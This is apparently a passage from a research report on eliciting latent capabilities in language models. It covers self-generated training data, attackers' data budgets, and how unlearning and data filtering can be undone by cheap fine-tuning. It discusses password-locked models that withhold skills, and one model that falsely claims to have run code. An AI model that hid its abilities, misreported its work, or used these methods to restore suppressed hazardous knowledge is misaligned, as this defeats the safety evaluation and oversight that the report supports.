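Expert judgement is faster but not fully reliable. In the test based on published protocols, each question described a procedure with a serious error and the result of following it. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience tried to say what had gone wrong, and their median score was 42%. They would probably have done better as graders, because judging an answer is easier than finding one, but even a specialist might let some wrong answers into the training set.

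Evaluators often have a language model grade the answers instead. For the long written questions on biological threats, OpenAI used its o1-preview model with a detailed marking scheme, checked the grades against a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the scheme where they differed. The grades therefore depended partly on expertise that people had written into the scheme. Without such a scheme, a model can grade only from its own knowledge, and it may give an answer credit because it sounds right.

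A grader can give high marks to an answer that looks right but wouldn't work. For example, a bread recipe that calls for 500 grams of salt and 10 grams of flour names the right ingredients, gives exact quantities and puts the steps in a sensible order, so a careless grader could score it highly. Most language models can detect the error in a bread recipe, but in a specialist field the grader may be unable to tell which quantity is wrong. If the target model then trains on the answers with the best grades, it learns to write confident protocols that fail.

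The final test can have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite texts on hazardous biology to contain false information, expecting that training on them would make a model less knowledgeable. Instead, it often raised the scores of their filtered models. They suspect that the false texts made biological language more familiar, which helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. On the original version of one test, always choosing the longest of four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

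A model's own mistaken writing might have a similar effect. An evaluator could train a model on fluent but wrong answers, see its multiple-choice score rise, and wrongly conclude that the training had uncovered hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this risk by removing questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and by using a second version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

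### Knowledge that a model never had

Even with a perfect verifier, self-training has trouble with facts the model never learned. Suppose a developer removes from the training data the only paper that gives the melting point of a new alloy. The model can then only guess the number. It can learn the number if someone who knows it marks the guesses, but it learns almost nothing about other alloys in the process. With a password-locked model, by contrast, a few good examples can unlock its other answers too.

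O'Brien and colleagues trained some models without most of the text on hazardous biology. They trained others with that text, then suppressed the knowledge with circuit breaking. When they trained both kinds further on unrelated Wikipedia text, the second kind quickly regained the knowledge and the first did not. The Wikipedia text couldn't have taught the hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the second kind of model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* makes the general point that adversarial fine-tuning can separate capabilities a model lacks from those that are only suppressed.

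The same problem affects *unlearning*, a family of methods that try to remove knowledge from a trained model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored the lost ability at negligible cost. Unlearning therefore often seems to hide knowledge rather than delete it.

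Restoring filtered knowledge takes far more text. O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered models as resistant to training on about 300 million tokens of such text, but Maiwald and colleagues interpret the same experiments as showing that the lost performance can return within that amount of training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one such run would cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable data set.

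Their own experiments used models that predict protein sequences rather than ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting such proteins. When they then trained the models on the missing sequences, performance recovered almost completely. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost at most about $79. But this training used the removed data. A model cannot replace that data with its own outputs, because it can only generate them from what it learned from the remaining data.

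Filtering also has to be thorough. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology data sets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way, and found that the two scored similarly in biology once neither refused. We would expect this if most facts appear in many places. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, the chance that all ten disappear is about one in a thousand. O'Brien and colleagues used a stricter filter, which removed every document with at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the main training text.

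Thinking Machines Lab cautions that a capable model might work out what a filter removed. A model that knows enough physics might narrow the alloy's melting point to a few degrees, and training on that result would let it recall the answer without repeating the reasoning. This is more plausible for facts that follow from general principles than for details discovered by trial and error. A model with a browser can also look a fact up, as gpt-oss could.

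Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that open models trained on their own answers in a hazardous area of chemistry improved little or got worse, while training them on a stronger model's answers closed a substantial part of the gap to a frontier model. The open models may have lacked knowledge that the stronger model's answers supplied. The result doesn't prove this, because self-training can also fail when a model has the knowledge but its training set contains too many mistakes.

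## Does self-generated data make limits on data access meaningless?

A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because making it dangerous would take a thousand expert demonstrations, and no likely attacker has them. The experiments with self-generated data suggest an objection:

1. A data budget counts only examples from outside the model.
2. A model can write as many examples as anyone wants.
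3. Training on those examples works as well as training on outside ones.
4. Therefore a data budget limits nobody.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises.

### Testing the premises

A developer could limit all training, including training on the model's own outputs, rather than only training on outside examples. O'Brien and colleagues described their filtered models by how many training steps and tokens they withstood. But a limit on training steps would stop almost nobody, since Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of such a run below $100. Limiting the number of expert answers makes more sense because they are scarce, unlike training steps.

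A model can write any number of examples. Wang and colleagues, for instance, turned 175 seed tasks into more than 52,000 instructions. But a model's examples eventually repeat themselves. Donoway and colleagues compare learning a task with many parts to collecting a full set of coupons by drawing them at random. If a task has 100 equally common parts, seeing them all takes about 520 examples on average, and later examples add nothing new. Generating more examples also won't cover a part the model never writes about.

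The argument depends most on whether self-written examples work as well as outside ones. Sometimes they work better, as when Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to recover a hidden skill at explaining programming mistakes. Training on answers from the same model at full ability recovered more of the skill than training on GPT-4's answers. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models that were also given a teacher's worked solutions learned to solve many problems that remained unsolved after ordinary reinforcement learning.

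Even good outside examples may do little for a model that lacks the skill. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 were enough to bring out much of the reasoning ability of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. An attacker with 30 examples would therefore be a serious concern for the largest model but perhaps not for the others, so the risk from a given number of examples is hard to judge without testing the model in question.

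A defender of data budgets can fairly reply that the objection applies only to skills the model already has. A budget of a thousand demonstrations assumes that the model would have to be taught the skill. But before release nobody knows which skills the model already has, so the developer has to test that assumption. Training the model on its own outputs is one of the less demanding tests. If the score jumps, the budget offered no protection. If it stays flat, the developer has some evidence for the budget, though the training may have failed for other reasons.

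### What an attacker runs short of instead

A limit on demonstrations matters very little when the model sometimes succeeds and a computer can check the result. Wei and colleagues needed only security exercises, their flags and a few hours on one processor to train a model on its own successes at those exercises. Someone training a model in another skill this way could run short of practice tasks or automatic tests, but not of worked answers.

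If the model has the skill but no program can check its answers, expert time becomes the limit. An attacker can avoid the checking with prompt-then-distill, but the trained model does no better than the prompted one. The attacker can also ask the model to judge its own answers. Self-checking may become a better substitute for an expert as models improve, which is the strongest reason to doubt that expert time will stay scarce. At present, how much it helps depends on the subject. In Song and colleagues' experiments, it helped a large model with sudoku but gave almost no help with trivia.

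A data budget is most useful when the model lacks the knowledge a task requires, because examples it writes itself are then unlikely to be as good as outside ones. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that, in a hazardous domain, a stronger model's answers helped models far more than their own did. The budget therefore has to cover every outside source of knowledge, including stronger models and documents, and not only human experts' demonstrations.

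In the last case, a model has the skill but withholds it. Its own answers may then be useless as training data, because the good ones never appear. Yet one good demonstration often unlocked the models that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked, so going from no outside examples to one can matter more than going from one to a thousand. Assuming that attackers have "fewer than 100" examples is therefore far from enough to rule out that they could unlock such a model. A model that was deliberately resisting might take more examples to unlock, but the developer can't rely on that.

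### A ledger for one skill

An example shows how the costs move around. All the numbers in it are invented.

A model that repairs faults in lift-control programs gets 2% of repairs right with a plain prompt and 30% with a carefully worded one. An evaluator has 300 faulty programs and wants 300 correct repairs to train the model on. An expert takes an hour to write a repair and six minutes to judge one. The same expert would need 80 hours to build a simulator that tests repairs automatically, or 40 hours to find the better prompt.

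| Route | Expert demonstrations | Attempts by the model | Repairs an expert judges | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writes every repair | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Rejection sampling, with the expert as verifier | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Rejection sampling, with the simulator as verifier | 0 | 15,000 | 0 | 80 |
| Prompt-then-distill, keeping every repair | 0 | 300 | 0 | 40 |
| Prompt-then-distill, with the expert keeping only correct repairs | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 140 |

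A budget of ten demonstrations would rule out only the first of the five routes, while a budget of 100 expert hours would rule out three, leaving the simulator and the unfiltered prompt. The unfiltered prompt requires the fewest resources, but about 210 of its 300 repairs are wrong, so a model that imitates them perfectly will be right only 30% of the time.

With an expert as the verifier, self-generated data can cost more than demonstrations. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the expert spends $6/p$ minutes of judging for each correct repair. This is cheaper than writing one only when

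$$\frac{6}{p}<60,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>10\%.$$

When 2% of the repairs are correct, finding each correct one takes five hours of expert judging, compared with 20 minutes with the good prompt. A better prompt therefore saves a lot of expert time even if the evaluator never trains on the unfiltered output.

Computing is cheap by comparison. If each attempt uses 5,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, then 15,000 attempts cost $75. Once the simulator exists, the prompt would save only about $70, which hardly justifies 40 hours of an expert's time.

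The table leaves out the time needed to write the 300 faulty programs. If an expert had to write those too, at 15 minutes each, every route would take another 75 hours. The model could write some of them, but its programs might not include the faults that matter most. The table also counts all correct repairs as equally useful, whoever wrote them. Experiments have found differences in both directions, so a complete table would need a column for the score after training.

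### Turning a few documents into many

Some self-generated data starts from real documents. Someone with a small collection has a model rewrite it many times, or write questions and answers about it, and then trains on the result. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) proposed this because a model needs to see a fact stated in hundreds or thousands of different ways to learn it, and a specialist document may state it only once. Their method picks out the people, things and ideas in the documents and has a model write about how they are connected. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same motive, reporting that continued training on a small collection in its original form was ineffective.

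Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, tested how much useful training text can come from one collection. They took 265 stories, about 1.6 million tokens, and produced up to 700 million tokens from them, roughly 400 times as much. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on this text and asked it questions about the stories without including them in the prompt. For comparison, they gave the original model a search tool that found relevant passages and put them in its prompt, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

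When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own training text, the gains tailed off. Questions and answers worked better than rewritten stories, but their gains also began to level off at around 350 million tokens. No single kind of text matched retrieval, even when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote it. Han and colleagues beat retrieval by mixing questions and answers with rewritten stories, all from the larger model. That mixture scored 67.0%, about 1.7 points more than retrieval.

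The larger model's rewritten stories raised scores by 4.5% on average compared with the smaller model's, but its questions and answers made almost no difference. Han and colleagues suggest that stories mainly teach facts, and questions mainly teach the model how to recall them. In support of this, adding questions about unrelated medical records to the rewritten stories gave better results than using the stories alone. Questions about the stories themselves helped even more, so they must have taught some facts as well. In this report's terms, the training combined teaching with elicitation, and an evaluator who saw only the final score could not tell how much each contributed.

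Han and colleagues estimate that larger models would need less training text to match retrieval. They put the amount at 102 times as many tokens as the original stories contained for a model with 14 billion parameters, and 813 times as many for one with 1.7 billion. Both figures are extrapolations, because these training runs stopped at 88 million tokens, about 50 times the original.

Rewriting existing documents is a poor substitute for collecting new ones. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 200 million tokens of web text, plus up to 32 rewritten versions of each document. The rewrites, about 3.7 billion tokens in total, improved the model about as much as 96 million more tokens of real text would have, so it took almost 40 rewritten tokens to replace one real token. Further rewriting seemed unlikely to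 help much. A better method, which inserted explanations of how each part of a document led to the next, matched the effect of about 160 million more real tokens.

In that study a larger outside model wrote the new text, so some of the benefit may have come from what that model had learned in its own training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch on a fixed collection, trained it to write a new document related to an existing one, and used the new documents for further training. This worked better than repeating the collection 20 times and gave a significant part of the benefit of 20 times as much real text. But their larger collection contained 50 billion tokens, so the result is weak evidence of what a model could do with a few hundred specialist papers.

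A data budget should count only the real documents, not the text rewritten from them. O'Brien and colleagues' figure is 300 million tokens, but Han and colleagues produced more than twice that amount from 265 stories, so a developer shouldn't assume that an attacker would have to find 300 million tokens of original documents. It doesn't follow that a few hundred papers would restore filtered scientific knowledge, because questions about events in a story are much easier to prepare for than a scientific task, and rewritten tokens are less useful than fresh ones.

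Anyone who has the documents may not need to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt, and retrieval was hard to beat in Han and colleagues' tests. But across three sets of documents, trained models with retrieval scored 9.1% higher in relative terms than untrained models with retrieval. An evaluator worried about a particular set of papers should therefore test training and retrieval together.

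### Counting bits instead of examples

A data budget that counts examples treats a random guess the same as an expert's solution. Donoway and colleagues' *excess description length* distinguishes between them by measuring how much a model learns from its training answers that also helps with new ones.

Suppose someone trains a model on 100 four-option questions whose answers are random. Each answer takes 2 bits to encode, so all 100 take 200 bits. The finished model can't predict new random answers any better, so 100 of those would also take 200 bits, and the excess is zero. The training data would still count as 100 examples in the budget, although the model learned nothing that applies to a new question.

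*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a skill, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching the model a skill it lacks takes orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. This pattern appeared in several families of models, on tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and reading comprehension. One explanation is that the example only tells the model which of its skills to use. If a task could mean any of eight things, three bits are enough to identify the right one.

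Donoway and colleagues also describe a direct test of this idea. Teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication written in a different form, cut the information it later needed for the task by a factor of 10 to 100. A few examples could then bring out an ability that the model would otherwise have had to learn.

The measure is harder to interpret when a model is trained on its own answers. Suppose the answers are unaltered samples, the model needs 40 bits to encode each one, and training changes nothing on average. Encoding 100 answers then takes 4,000 bits before training, and encoding 100 new ones takes 4,000 bits afterwards, so the excess is zero. If the evaluator samples at a lower temperature, the answers are more regular and the model can learn to predict them. The excess then becomes positive, even though nobody has supplied an expert answer or checked the model's answers.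 A positive excess shows that the model's predictions changed in a way that carries over to similar answers, but not whether an expert, a verifier or a sampling setting caused the change.

Filtering the outputs gives a more useful result. If a perfect verifier accepts 1% of a model's attempts, encoding each accepted answer with the model initially takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, more bits than encoding it with a model that always succeeded in the same ways. Suppose the evaluator trains on 100 accepted answers, each to a different problem. The total excess is 6.6 bits if the model learns to solve every problem from the first answer, and about 330 bits if it improves evenly over all 100. The lower figure suggests that the skill was latent. But the evaluator had to collect about 10,000 attempts in either case, so the excess is a poor measure of the effort required.

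A model can also absorb bits from its own mistakes. If its programs regularly return repeated words in the wrong order, training on them makes the mistake more predictable. An evaluator who measured progress on more of the model's own programs would find a positive excess, even though the model had become worse at the task. The evaluator therefore needs to measure progress on correct answers from another source. Donoway and colleagues' proof that the average excess cannot be negative then does not apply, because it assumes that the training and test answers come from the same source.

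Even when the training answers are good, a model can get better at predicting them without getting much better at solving problems, as happened with the smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. A model can also absorb bits by learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the text that contains the answer. The result also depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues have so far worked out the measure only for supervised fine-tuning.

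Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that, in reinforcement learning, a model's sampled answers contain no useful signal about how to do the task better unless they come with a reward. They therefore suggest counting the verdicts on those answers, which hold all the useful information, at most one bit each. In one of their experiments, a model tried 7,500 school mathematics problems four times each in each of three rounds, which produced 90,000 verdicts and so at most 90,000 bits. Producing that many verdicts takes almost no effort with an answer key, but an expert who spent six minutes on each would need 9,000 hours.

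This understates what training without a verifier can do. Zhang and colleagues' models improved after training on unchecked programs, guided only by a change in sampling settings. But when the aim is to find rare correct answers, the number of verdicts from a verifier is a better measure of the effort required than the number of demonstrations.

### Counting the parameters that have to change

If a model already has a skill, a very small change to its weights should bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tested this by training small numbers of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands, which is still a tiny share of the parameters in a model with billions.

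Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a change that fits into 26 bytes. The model's score on school mathematics rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on written solutions, with the same number of parameters, reached 83%.

Some of that improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Another table in the same paper, which takes its starting scores from earlier work, already puts the untrained model at 88.2% on the same test, and the prompt or required format could explain the difference. The harder tests are better evidence. Across six sets of mathematics problems, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

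The size of the change to the model might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. Donoway and colleagues find that training a small set of parameters starts to work less well than training the whole model once each trained parameter has to absorb too much information. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for latent skills, and 1 bit or more for skills the model had to learn. With 10,000 trained parameters, that means 100 to 1,000 bits for a latent skill and at least 10,000 for a new one. Donoway and colleagues do not yet have a theory that explains these limits.

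Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a similar idea to look for hidden behaviours. A model can usually learn a new behaviour if every parameter is free to change, so full training doesn't show whether the behaviour was already there. They trained a random share of a small set of added parameters, and divided the resulting score by the score after training all of them:

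$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a share of the parameters}}{\text{score after training all of them}}.$$

One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes generates false claims that it has run code. An earlier search had found prompts that produced these claims, but none that produced angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs. Training 5% of the added parameters gave an $R$ of 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. The model learned nothing when too few parameters were trained, and training all of them removed the difference between the behaviours.

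This method tests for things a model can do but rarely does. It doesn't show whether a model could design a working experiment or repair a lift. Kane and colleagues also needed examples of each behaviour, usually several hundred, and they did not establish how often the method is wrong. Extending the method to capabilities would require a comparison with a model known to lack the skill, and such a model may be hard to find when the skill is new and dangerous.

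None of these counts works as a security limit, because a limit on attackers has to count something they might not be able to get. An attacker who has a model's weights can train as many parameters as the hardware allows, not just 13. An evaluator can still use the number of bits or parameters to find out how close a model is to a skill.

### Limits in threat models and rules

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss limited the attacker's computing power and expertise. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good reinforcement learning systems, the ability to collect data on the dangerous subject, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The objection to data budgets doesn't affect this threat model, because the attacker can already collect the data.

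The lift example shows what a computing budget of that size could buy. If the model got only one repair in a million right, finding 300 correct ones would take 300 million attempts and cost about $1.5 million at the earlier price, plus the cost of running the simulator. The simulator would also have to be almost free of errors, or the wrong repairs it accepted would outnumber the right ones. Having an expert judge the attempts instead would take 30 million hours. The same computing budget is therefore a weak limit on skills that a computer can check and a strong one on skills that only people can judge.

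A developer can also define the limit in terms of people's capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* bases the strength of the assessment on whether the red team is more capable than the attackers it represents. This approach can account for self-generated data without a separate budget, as long as the red team uses such data. A team that had 20 experts write demonstrations but never sampled the model thousands of times could miss capabilities that a single programmer with a simulator would find.

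Company policies and the European Union's code of practice refer to elicitation and fine-tuning, but a commitment to fine-tune a model doesn't specify how much data, computing or expert help to use. Training on ten expert demonstrations and training on ten million filtered attempts are both fine-tuning, but they test for different attackers. For the lift model, a developer could state that it assumed an attacker with the 300 practice programs, a working simulator, 100 hours of expert help, $1.5 million of computing and any published document, and that its own evaluators had used at least as much. Readers could then object to particular figures.

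The figures would need regular revision. If another model could build the simulator in an afternoon, for example, the 80 expert hours would no longer count. Redwood Research points out that while a model stays secure on its developer's servers, the developer can repeat its tests as methods improve and respond to the results. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies if a new test reveals a danger, so the original limits have to allow for verifiers that don't exist yet.
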